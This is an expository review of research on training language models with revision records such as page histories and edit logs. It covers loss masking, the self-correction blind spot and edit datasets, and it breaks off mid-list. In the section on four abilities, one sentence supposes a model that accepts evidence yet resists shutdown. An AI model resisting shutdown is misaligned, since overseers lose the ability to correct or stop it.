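# Training language models on records of people changing their minds

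## What the question is and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developer repeatedly adjusts it to better predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents. Most of these documents are finished text, meaning final versions from which the writers have removed the drafts, mistakes and objections. A smaller number are revision records, which preserve an earlier version of a text, a later version and, at best, the reason for the change. Examples include Wikipedia's page histories and the logs in which programmers keep every change to their code. The question is whether a model that learns from revision records acquires different habits of belief from one that learns only from finished text. For example, it might be more willing to drop a claim when given good evidence against it.

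An invented example makes the difference concrete. An encyclopedia article contains the sentence "The lighthouse at Harrow Point entered service in November 1871." The page history holds three earlier versions, each with a comment from its editor:

1. "The lighthouse at Harrow Point dates from 1858." Comment: "Date is from the tourist leaflet."
2. "The lighthouse at Harrow Point dates from 1868." Comment: "The builder's contract is from 1868, so the leaflet must be wrong."
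3. "The lighthouse at Harrow Point dates from around 1870." Comment: "A contract only tells us when someone ordered the work. Can't find when they finished."

The comment on the final version reads: "Found the keeper's log. First entry is 9 November 1871."

A model can learn a date and a way of phrasing it from the finished sentence. The history contains the same date, but also several places where the next words depend on how a reason bears on a claim. If the training file puts each comment before the new wording, it helps the model predict "around 1870" after the remark about the contract if it represents that a contract is poor evidence for a completion date and that poorer evidence calls for a vaguer claim. The finished sentence gives no practice at this. But a model could also learn something much simpler from the history, that dates change whenever an editor complains. If it learned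 only that, it would have learned to give way to complaints regardless of the reasons behind them.

Some edits involve no change of mind. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses a distinction from the logic of belief between revision, where somebody learns more about an unchanged world, and update, where the world changes. If the lighthouse closes next year and an editor changes "is" to "was", the page history will look much like that of a correction, though nobody had been wrong.

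There is some evidence that finished text leaves out something a model could use. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They used a language model to add the missing background and reasoning to mathematical web pages, then continued training a small model on the expanded pages. The small model solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw pages and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases of them. However, the added reasoning was a model's tidy reconstruction, and the experiment did not test what a model learns from an author who discovers they were wrong.

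*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), a paper on methods for changing single facts inside a model, is more sceptical. It argues that next-token prediction has little to do with belief revision, partly because pretraining data is static. Revision records complicate that argument because a page history is a static file that records a sequence of changes. It is an empirical question whether learning to predict such a file teaches a model to revise its beliefs or only to produce text that looks like revision.

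### Training stages and loss masking

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge and varied corpus. Later, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are together called post-training.

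Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for an intermediate phase, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised documents with general ones. Midtraining suits revision records, which are often too long for the short passages used in ordinary pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA that uses hundreds of billions of tokens and includes proposed code changes, reviewers' discussions and commit histories.

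The choice of training stage could matter a good deal, because a later stage may only be able to strengthen what the model learned in an earlier one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models and artificial arithmetic problems set in different kinds of stories. Reinforcement learning failed to extend the skill to a kind of story that made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded when the share was 1%. If habits of revision behave the same way, a small number of revision records early in training might matter more than their share of the data suggests, but arithmetic differs enough from belief that the analogy is weak evidence.

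Researchers have also begun to use these middle stages to shape an AI system's character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2,500 synthetic documents that associate compassion for sentient beings with being a helpful assistant, but contain no sentence telling the model to care about animals. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) reports that a training mixture of about 12 million tokens, including documents rewritten from scientific papers, installed dispositions towards welfare in models from several families. Both corpora rely on what the documents are about, whereas revision records would have to work through their form. They would also have a different target, an epistemic disposition, which is a stable tendency in how a model forms, states, defends and revises claims.

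An obvious difficulty is that revision records contain text nobody wants a model to write, such as the date 1858. Loss masking is the usual remedy. In ordinary training the model incurs a penalty, the loss, for each token:

loss = −log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. A loss mask multiplies the penalty on chosen tokens by zero. The model still uses those tokens as context when it predicts what follows, but it isn't trained to produce them.

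*Reviser* (2026) gives a simple example of masking. It describes a model that writes by moving a cursor, typing and deleting. In part of its training material, one token in twenty is preceded by a wrong word and its immediate deletion. The mask covers only the wrong word, so the model learns to delete mistakes without learning to make them. Masks also matter for agentic traces, the logs of an AI agent's steps on a task. Much of the text in these logs comes from search engines and other tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns developers to mask all of that text, since the model should not learn to produce words it didn't generate. Singhal and colleagues point out that pretraining typically applies no mask. A page history included at that stage therefore trains the model to write the superseded claims as well as the corrections.

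Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that every token serves in training both as a target to predict and as context for later predictions, and that even a well-placed mask removes only the first role. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a model's training text with either random words or plausible ones that fitted the words before, and included these errors as targets only, as context only, or as both. Plausible errors did less harm than random ones as targets but more harm as context. Masking the plausible errors did not reduce the damage, even though the researchers knew the position of every error. Flagging the same positions as unreliable in the input reduced it by about 40%.

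The date 1858 is a plausible error, and an editor's comment acts a little like that flag. The result therefore gives some reason to keep the comments when turning page histories into training data, rather than rely on a mask alone. The parallel is imperfect because the text after an error in the experiment didn't address it, while later text in a page history does, and that response is the part one hopes the model will learn from.

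### Four abilities that are easy to run together

"Open to correction" can describe at least four abilities, and each has its own experiments. One is the ability of a model to correct its own slip without new information, as when it writes that a lighthouse opened in 1781 and changes the date to 1871 a line later. Experimenters can study this ability by giving a model problems with checkable answers and counting how often it recovers after a wrong step.

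Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of the dates a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Researchers can measure calibration over a large set of questions without the model changing any of its answers, and a perfectly calibrated model might still handle a new document badly.

Belief updating means changing the probability given to a claim in response to evidence. An experimenter might show the model the keeper's log and see how far its confidence in 1868 falls. Probability theory supplies a standard for the size of the change:

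odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

If a first entry in 1871 is twenty times less likely when the light was already working in 1868 than when it was not, the odds on 1868 should fall by a factor of twenty. They should hardly change if the new document is another tourist leaflet copied from the first. Tests therefore need both cases that call for revision and cases that don't. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie and colleagues (2024) tested about thirty models and found that they generally struggled to revise their beliefs when new information called for it. The models that were good at revising often did worse when no revision was needed, so a test with only cases that call for revision would have ranked them too high. More recent work also varies the kind of evidence. *Do Language Models Rethink After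 Retraction?* (2026), for example, examines belief revision after the support for a belief disappears.

From here on, "open-mindedness" means the disposition behind good updating, a readiness to change a view when the reasons offered warrant it and as far as they warrant it. Requiring that the reasons warrant the change separates open-mindedness from sycophancy, which gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence for it deserves.

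An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification or shutdown by those entitled to order it. They may give the order without an argument, so accepting it need not involve a change of belief. A model could find a piece of evidence convincing and still resist shutdown, or stop work on command while still judging the command a mistake. Researchers therefore need to test corrigibility by giving a model orders and observing what it does, and a good score on belief updating can't replace those tests.

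### Why changes of mind might be worth learning from

The philosophical interest in these records starts from a puzzle about how to respond when someone else changes their mind. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, imagines two philosophers, Alex, who is for pragmatism, and Brisa, who is against it. In one version of the story they have always disagreed. In the other, Alex once held Brisa's view and gave it up. Brisa seems to have more reason to reconsider in the second version, even though she hears no new argument.

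Woodard explains that Brisa can learn something about the state of the evidence from Alex's history. Alex used to make the same objections she does, so she can no longer assume he never found them convincing. He has probably spent longer on the question or corrected some fault in his reasoning, and he may have been persuaded by something she has not yet encountered. This gives Brisa a reason to reopen the inquiry but does not oblige her to adopt his view, and she may end up keeping her own.

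Finished text leaves out this kind of information. A reader of the final lighthouse article cannot tell that somebody believed the leaflet until they saw the contract. But Woodard also gives reasons to discount many reported changes of mind. Some people are fickle, and others shift under social pressure or for advantage, as several nominees for US government posts seemed to do before their confirmation hearings in 2025. Memory is also unreliable, and people tend to improve the story of their own conversion. A page history is more reliable than a memoir here because it keeps the earlier claim as it stood at the time, though the editor's stated reason for changing it may still be a rationalisation.

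Shields (2025), in *On the value of changing your mind*, asks how anyone can tell a person who cares about the truth from one who is good at appearing to. A public relations expert, for example, can produce arguments and evidence to serve an employer. Shields argues that the best sign of a real commitment to truth is changing your mind in response to good evidence when you are likely to lose money, friendships or pride by doing so, because the likely loss does as much as anything can to rule out an ulterior motive. Shields also imagines a know-it-all who is right about everything, but only because being right is so satisfying. Nobody could tell from this person's answers what they would do if a false belief were more satisfying than the true one. The case resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who treats inexperienced customers fairly because it is good for business.

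A finished article, even a correct one, doesn't show how its author would have treated contrary evidence. This is a reason to look at the drafts, but a weaker reason to expect a model to benefit from them. A model that has learned to write "I was wrong about this" gives up no income and loses no friends, so the sentence could be the kind of performance that worries Shields. The lighthouse editors also risked very little. Their page history may be good material for learning how evidence bears on a date, though it may reveal little about anyone's devotion to truth.

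### How much direct evidence exists

The experiment that would answer the question starts with two identical models. One is trained on full human revision records and the other on the final versions of the same documents, with everything else kept equal. Both are then tested for belief updating or open-mindedness, including on cases where the right response is to keep the original belief. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

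Several studies come close to addressing this question. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) uses the paired design, fine-tuning six models twice each, once on whole programs and once on sequences of edits, for equal numbers of training steps. But a program generated the edits, and the tests measured only coding. Singhal and colleagues used real human records on a very large scale, but also scored the results on software tasks. Betz and Richardson, in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, study belief, but their models learn from texts by simulated authors whose opinions the experimenters specify in full, not from records of people revising their views. *IdeaTrail* (2026) offers logs of the whole process of arriving at a research idea, reconstructed from finished work. It acknowledges the resulting hindsight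 bias and includes no experiment on what a model learns from the logs.

The evidence on this question is therefore indirect. It comes from related experiments on mathematics, code, search and argument, most of which measured how well a model performs a task, not how it treats a claim that has been challenged. Drawing a conclusion about open-mindedness from any of them requires a further inference, and reasonable people will disagree about those inferences.

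The missing experiment would also be hard to run fairly, because a page history can be many times longer than the page. If both models are trained on the same lighthouses, the one given histories sees far more text, and any advantage might come from the extra text. Giving both models the same amount of text would mean that the history model covers far fewer lighthouses. The history also contains facts that the final page omits, such as the existence of the contract, so a fair comparison would probably need a third model trained on the same versions and comments in scrambled order.

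## How rarely ordinary training text shows anyone revising

The case for training on revision records rests on the assumption that ordinary training text seldom shows people noticing and fixing their mistakes. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this for mathematics in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of web pages used to train models in mathematical reasoning. They had a language model count how often each document showed four behaviours: backtracking (explicitly giving up an approach that isn't working), verification (checking a result), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. The researchers chart the average counts per document but give no figures in the text, where they write only that backtracking and verification "appear infrequently".

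This supports the premise for mathematical pages, which may be unusually polished because people tend to publish a solution after they have found it. A forum thread about car repair could easily contain more changes of mind. The count also covered dead ends in problem-solving, so it would probably have missed a historian who changes their mind about when an event happened after reading a new document.

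Models do learn something about correction from ordinary web text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested 40 snapshots of the open model family OLMo-2, saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each snapshot reasoning with a planted error, followed by the word "Wait,". They used six sets of problems, and in 231 of the 240 pairings of snapshot and problem set, the snapshot recovered from at least one error. When they replaced the planted errors with the models' own earlier mistakes, the number fell to 154. Counting a single recovery as success is a lenient standard, but the second test was also hard, because it used only questions that every snapshot of that size had got wrong.

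Snapshots with more pretraining recovered from planted errors more often. Across the six problem sets, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute ranged from 0.70 to 0.84. Progress on the snapshots' own mistakes was less even. On one set of coding puzzles, the correlation was 0.70 for acknowledging an error and 0.69 for reaching the right answer, so the two improved together. On trivia questions the figures were 0.73 and 0.09, and on grade-school mathematics 0.75 and 0.26. The selection of hard questions probably explains some of this gap, but the results still suggest that on some tasks a model can learn to acknowledge errors before it learns to correct them.

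### Adding the missing behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the shortage matters. They had noticed that the same reinforcement learning helped one small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, much more than another of similar size, Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Both models began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Qwen already backtracked and checked its results before this training. Llama rarely did, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen in it.

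The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that another model had written to display chosen behaviours. When the solutions included backtracking, reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. When they were replaced with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement. Solutions that displayed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones. This is mildly encouraging for revision records, which are full of false claims.

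They then applied the intervention to pretraining text. They sorted OpenWebMath documents into those that showed the four behaviours and those that showed almost none. A language model rewrote each document as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer, producing two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on one dataset or the other and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on documents with the four behaviours matched Qwen, while the control model improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

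The control set matches the enriched set in format and quantity, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the source of the behaviours. The main text describes the rewriting as preserving whatever behaviours the documents already had. According to the appendix, however, the instructions for the enriched set explicitly asked for the target behaviours, and those for the control set did not. The rewriting model may therefore have invented some of the backtracking, as with the reconstructed reasoning that Ruan and colleagues added to web pages. The enriched text also combined all four behaviours, and the test was a number puzzle. The experiment does show that a small amount of text showing the process of thought can change what later training achieves.

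Kou, Tian and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025). They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's performance would change if one training example counted slightly more. After fine-tuning a model on about 17,000 reasoning traces, they compared the estimated influence of a trace with and without particular sentences. Passages devoted to finding another approach after reaching a correct answer, which an author would almost certainly cut from a finished text, helped in both mathematics and code.

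### The self-correction blind spot

A separate line of work starts from models that can recognise a mistake and yet leave it standing in their own answers. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in two positions. In one condition the user's message contains both the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the claim that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the user at some length, but leaves the identical error in its own reply and stops. The blind spot measures the gap between the two conditions:

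blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer to grade-school problems 65.2% of the time when the error came from the user, but 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own reply. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, is 97% here and would be zero if the position of the error made no difference. The current version of the paper reports an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 open models without special training in extended reasoning.

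Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to roughly 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The average accuracies of the 14 models were:

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
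| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics, with errors models really made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to find most of these errors. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that reconsidered its answer at every "Wait", with or without a reason, would not be penalized. The result shows that models have an unused ability to correct themselves, but it doesn't show whether they can distinguish answers that need correcting from answers that don't.

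The 64.5% also depends on planted errors, and Tsui cautions against reading it as the rate at which deployed models miss their own mistakes. When models were shown mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, this time as text from the user, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, whether the text was presented as their own or the user's.

### Post-training data as the cause

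Tsui blames the data used in post-training. An audit of eight datasets counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm". In five widely used collections of ordinary example responses, the median response contained none and the 95th-percentile response contained one. In two large collections of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because the traces are far longer than ordinary responses and "But" often introduces no correction, but the words are still strikingly rare in ordinary responses. According to Tsui, this is because the people who write and rate example responses prefer polished ones without visible mistakes, which would mean that post-training data is finished text too.

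To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, yet the improvement appeared on mathematical problems, which suggests that the model learned a general habit rather than more mathematics. Part of the reduction occurred because accuracy on errors in the user's message fell in two of the three problem sets, which by itself lowers the ratio. Most of the reduction, however, reflects better correction of errors in the model's own replies. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy after such errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

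*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a smaller pilot experiment in which a model with access to the solution corrected faulty reasoning, and a student model without the solution trained on the corrections that passed a check. The student became better at predicting corrections it hadn't seen. But when it had to continue from an error on its own, it did worse than a student trained by the standard method. The datasets covered only 125 and 102 questions, so the result is weak evidence about training on a large scale. Still, it shows that a model can reach lower loss on corrections, which training on a page history would directly produce, without getting better at correcting errors.

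Tsui's result also raises a problem for page histories. An editor who replaces "1868" with "around 1870" is usually correcting somebody else, and models already correct other people's errors fairly well. If the weakness is in how a model treats its own words, it may be more useful to train on records of writers revising their own drafts, or on files that present an edit that way. Nobody seems to have compared the two.

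### An explanation from generation itself

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a rival account in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. Autoregressive language models produce text one token at a time, feeding each token back in before choosing the next. On their account, an error disturbs the model's internal state, and this disturbance can persist or grow as the model writes on, until the rest of the text fits the error. If hₜ is the internal state at step t, the matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small disturbance passes from one step to the next. The product of these matrices over the whole text, F, describes the disturbance's overall effect.

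The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It gives the long-run factor by which repeated application of F stretches a disturbance, so every disturbance eventually fades if and only if ρ is below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu state a theorem that the blind spot occurs if and only if ρ is at least 1. They report a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for Llama-3-8B, and 1.22 and 61.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For two models that they class as trained by reinforcement learning, they report 0.81 and 9.8% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B) and 0.74 and 7.4% (QwQ-32B).

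The account explains the effect of "Wait" poorly, despite the seemingly impressive match. It predicts that a word will trigger correction if its effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is above 1, this threshold is negative, so any word would trigger correction, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the prediction vacuous in that case. To recover the 89.3% reduction, they set ρ to 0.95, but under their theorem there is no blind spot to reduce at that value. They also present 64.5% as the average over their four text models, but the individual results average about 36%.

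This account is partly compatible with the explanation based on training data. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that fine-tuning on error-free examples pushes ρ above 1 and that reinforcement learning brings it down. If they are right, the training data is still the cause, and ρ describes how its effect appears inside the model.

### What separates the two accounts

Tsui's design already counts against an explanation that relies on the model generating the error, because the experimenter types in the error in both conditions. The conditions differ only in the label that marks who is speaking and the position that goes with that label.

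Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, further isolated the effect of the label. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. The original error stayed where it was, so any disturbance it caused should have continued. Yet with the external copy, the rate of explicit rejection rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with a significant gain in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. In a control with one model, a second copy inside its own reasoning raised the rate by only a non-significant 6.7 points. Replacing the word "memory" in the label with a nonsense string cut the rejection rate from 70% to 30%. A habit learned from training data could easily depend on a label's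 meaning, but the spectral account gives no reason to expect this.

The outcome measured here was explicit rejection, rather than whether the final answer was correct. In the two models Chen and colleagues checked, 70–77% of final answers were already correct without an external copy, and adding one made no significant difference. The models had often replaced the wrong number without comment, so their own output resembled finished text.

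A more decisive test would estimate ρ before and after fine-tuning on Tsui's 5,306 traces. If the blind spot shrank while ρ stayed above 1, the theorem would be false. If ρ fell below 1, both accounts could be right. Another test would use models that have only been pretrained, since they have not yet learned the labels of a conversation. These models could have a blind spot under the spectral account, but Tsui's explanation gives no reason to expect one. The Essential AI experiments can't settle this because they did not place the same error in both positions.

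Reinforcement learning seems to shrink the effect without always removing it. Tsui found small and sometimes negative blind spots in reasoning models, many of which had this training. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected every planted error, whatever the label. Qwen3-30B, with reasoning switched on, still gained 30 points when the claim reappeared as a memory, but showed no significant gain when it came from a user or a tool. The low figure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning helps, and if anything supports the explanation from training data, because its developer trained it by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's traces.

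How well a model corrects its own errors also depends on whether it runs with a visible train of thought. Qwen3-14B can run either way with the same weights. In Tsui's tests, its accuracy after an error in its own reply averaged 84.3% with thinking on and 11.7% with it off. Adding "Wait" with thinking off raised accuracy to 86.8%. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

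## Revision histories of prose and how they become training data

Some websites save every version of their text, and researchers have turned these archives into large datasets of edited prose. *WikiAtomicEdits* (Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018) contains 43 million small edits from Wikipedia in eight languages, each of which inserts or deletes a single continuous phrase in a sentence. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) introduced IteraTeR, a set of 31,631 document revisions from Wikipedia, Wikinews and the abstracts of scientific preprints. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) contains 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles that 22 news outlets published between 2006 and 2021. *WPTokens* (2026) covers the article histories of French Wikipedia up to April 2026.

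The three older corpora come with some information about what the edits do:

| Corpus | Edits that change or add content | Edits to wording only | Reason for the edit | Same writer before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAtomicEdits, by Faruqui and colleagues | 67% of 100 sampled insertions | 20% | Not included | Unknown, often different people |
| IteraTeR, by Du and colleagues | 22% of 4,018 hand-labelled edits | 76% | A category that annotators chose | Usually for abstracts, often not elsewhere |
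| NewsEdits, by Spangher and colleagues | About 16% of edited sentences mention different events | Not measured | Not included | Unknown |

### Why a changed text need not be a changed mind

The first two rows do not contradict each other, because they count different things. Faruqui and colleagues sampled only insertions, and the most common type, 43% of the sample, supplies new information, such as a population figure for another year. The corpus also leaves out all replacements, such as changing "1868" to "1871". The insertions closest to a change of mind are the 24% that refine a claim, as when an editor adds "apparent" to a mention of somebody's history of abuse. The word "allegedly" made up about 10 in every thousand inserted adverbs, compared with 1 in a thousand across Wikipedia. A model could learn from such edits which kinds of claim need a hedge, but the sentence does not include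 the evidence that prompted the editor.

In IteraTeR, most edits make the text clearer (40%) or fix its grammar (23%). The 22% that change the meaning include both corrections and additions. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a method's reported accuracy rises from 78% to 83%, which could be a correction or a later improvement to the method. People labelled only about 2% of the edits, and a classifier labelled the rest. When the classifier marked an edit as a change of meaning, it was right 44% of the time, so filtering the full dataset for changes of meaning would return mostly edits of other kinds. The histories are also short. About 81% of the revisions are a document's first, and only 28 are a fifth.

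News articles also change because the story is still going on. Spangher and colleagues found that 43.5% of edited sentence pairs mention an event, and that 37.1% of these mention different events before and after the edit. Typical changes are from "injured" to "died" and from "election" to "won". Most of these edits probably record a change in the world, so nobody had to give up a belief. A follow-up, *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024), used a classifier to separate factual, stylistic and narrative edits across the whole corpus. Politics and sport had the highest levels of factual updating, which is consistent with reporters adding votes and goals as they came in.

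So nobody has measured what share of edits records a change of mind. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys the schemes researchers use to classify edits. A common one separates edits that preserve meaning from those that change it, and divides the second group into elaboration, simplification and verification. Even verification doesn't isolate changes of mind, because it covers both correcting a fact and adding a citation for a claim that was already true. The 22% in IteraTeR is best read as a rough ceiling on the share of edits in that dataset that record a change of mind.

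Revision histories often show an edit without the reason for it. Wikipedia asks editors to summarise each change, but the comments in the lighthouse example are better than most real ones. *Edisum* (2024) reports a hand-coded sample of 100 edits to English Wikipedia from August 2023. About 80% of the summaries described what had changed, but only 30–40% addressed why. About 35% counted as misleading, generally because they were too vague (such as "updated") or mentioned only part of the edit. In *One Document, Many Revisions*, Rajagopal, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to fill such gaps by training a model to write descriptions of edits. These descriptions can help readers follow a page history, but they are guesses about the editor's purpose.

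Cleaning the data can remove still more of the argument. *WPTokens* leaves out talk pages, where editors discuss disputed changes. It also excludes reverts from its comparison of versions, so that vandalism and its removal don't appear in the text. This makes sense for studying how people write, and the reverts remain available as metadata. But editors also revert each other in honest disagreements, and training a model only on the cleaned sequence would leave out cases where a claim is removed, restored and removed again.

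Who wrote each version matters because of the blind spot that Tsui found. Wikipedia's editors mostly correct one another. Preprint authors revise their own work, but IteraTeR includes only their abstracts. Lan and colleagues list a dataset of about 3,000 sentence pairs from student essays and another of 11,600 pairs from the publisher F1000Research, which also keeps the peer reviews and the authors' responses. The F1000Research data comes closest to a record of people facing objections to their own work and saying what they did in response, though authors who want to be published have a motive to give in to reviewers. The F1000Research dataset is also several thousand times smaller than WikiAtomicEdits. *ScholaWrite* (2025) records the scholarly writing process from end to end, so it should capture changes that authors make before a reviewer sees the text.

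### From a page history to a training file

A developer who has a page history must still decide how to show it to a model. Suppose that the article on the Harrow Point lighthouse has five versions. Versions 1 and 2 give the height of the tower as 31 metres. The editor of version 3 changes this to 34 and comments, "31 is from the builder's plans. The coastguard survey measured 34." Versions 4 and 5 keep the new figure and tidy up other sentences. The main options are:

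| Format | What goes into the file | What happens to the height |
|---|---|---|
| Final version only | Version 5 | It is 34 |
| All versions, unordered | Five separate pages, scattered among other documents | It is 31 in 40% of copies and 34 in 60% |
| Ordered versions | Versions 1 to 5 in sequence | 31 gives way to 34 and doesn't return |
| Ordered versions with comments | The same, with each comment before the version it explains | 31 gives way to 34 after someone cites a survey |
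| Edit operations | The first version, then a list of changes | The instruction is to replace 31 with 34 |

Training on only the final version raises a single probability, p(x₅), where x₅ is the text of version 5. This is ordinary pretraining, and it is hard to improve on if the goal is for the model to know the tower's height.

Unordered copies are worse than the final version for that purpose and have few other advantages. The model is trained on the same page with two different heights and nothing to indicate which came later. It predicts best by matching the frequencies of the two figures, which means giving 31 a probability of 0.4. Those frequencies depend on how often people edited the page while each figure stood, not on the evidence. If the error had survived for forty versions before one final correction, the old figure would appear in 98% of the copies.

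Ordered versions change what the model has to predict. Reid and Neubig (2022), in *Learning to Model Editing Processes*, wrote the probability of a whole history as a product with one factor for each version. With the editors' comments included as context, the two objectives are:

finished text: p(x_N)

revision history: p(x₁ | x₀, c₁) × p(x₂ | x₀, x₁, c₂) × … × p(x_N | x₀, …, x_N₋₁, c_N)

Here x₀ is usually an empty page, x_N is the final version and cᵢ is the comment on version i. Many histories can end in the same final page. Without comments, adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end in x_N gives p(x_N). In theory, a model of histories is therefore also a model of finished pages, but training on finished pages doesn't depend on which history produced them.

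In the lighthouse file, a version with the figure 31 is followed once by another 31 and once by 34. Without comments, a model can do no better than assign even odds to whether the figure will change, so its loss is one bit at each of these two steps. A version with 34 is always followed by another 34. If the comment about the survey is placed before version 3, the model can reduce its loss by weighing the survey against the plans. One page would teach it very little, but the same relation between reasons and changes could recur across millions of pages.

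One drawback of ordered files is that the wrong height comes first, with nothing before it to suggest an error. A model trained only on such files might well answer 31 if it had to state the height without seeing an earlier version. Developers could reduce this risk by also training on final pages or by labelling old versions as superseded. A loss mask is another option, though the finding by Yuan and colleagues about plausible errors suggests that it may not be enough.

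Some evidence suggests that keeping related texts together helps. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model write up to 32 paraphrases of each of 164,000 web pages, and used them to train a small model with 300 million parameters. With the paraphrases shuffled as separate documents, the model predicted real web text as well as if it had trained on 1.48 times as much real data. When the researchers joined the paraphrases of each page into one long file, the figure rose to 1.64. In a smaller test with eight paraphrases per page, placing the original page after its paraphrases worked slightly better than placing it before them. But paraphrases don't correct one another, so the experiment supports grouping the versions of a page but provides little evidence about ordering them chronologically.

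### Edit operations and the PEER cycle

Full histories are long and repetitive. A 5,000-word article with 200 versions comes to a million words, most of them copies. Reid and Neubig assembled a dataset of 2.5 million edits from English Wikipedia, along with a similar one from programmers' commit histories. In the Wikipedia data, 82.4% of the text stayed the same from one version to the next. They therefore split each step into two predictions:

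p(next version | earlier versions) = p(operations | earlier versions) × p(new words | operations, earlier versions)

The operations are keep, delete, replace and insert. For version 3 of the lighthouse page, the model should predict "keep" for every word except "31", which it should replace with "34". The researchers compressed each earlier edit into a short summary of the spans it had changed. Their largest setting gave the model the current version and the two edits before it.

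*PEER* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2022) trains a model to work in a cycle of four steps, which give it its name: plan, edit, explain, repeat. Given a text and up to three documents with background information, the model first writes a plan, such as "add more information", and then rewrites the text accordingly. It can explain the edit in a comment or by citing a document, and the cycle then starts again from the new text. Wikipedia doesn't record plans and explanations separately, so the researchers used each editor's comment as a stand-in for both. Before training, they removed edits that other people had reverted, edits by bots, and edits that touched more than two paragraphs.

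Much of the record was still missing or poor, so they trained four models, each of which predicts a different part of the cycle from the others:

- PEER-Edit reads the old text and the documents, and writes the plan and the new text. This is the model that people would use.
- PEER-Undo reads the new text and the documents, and guesses the plan and the old text.
- PEER-Explain reads both texts and the documents, and writes a comment on the change.
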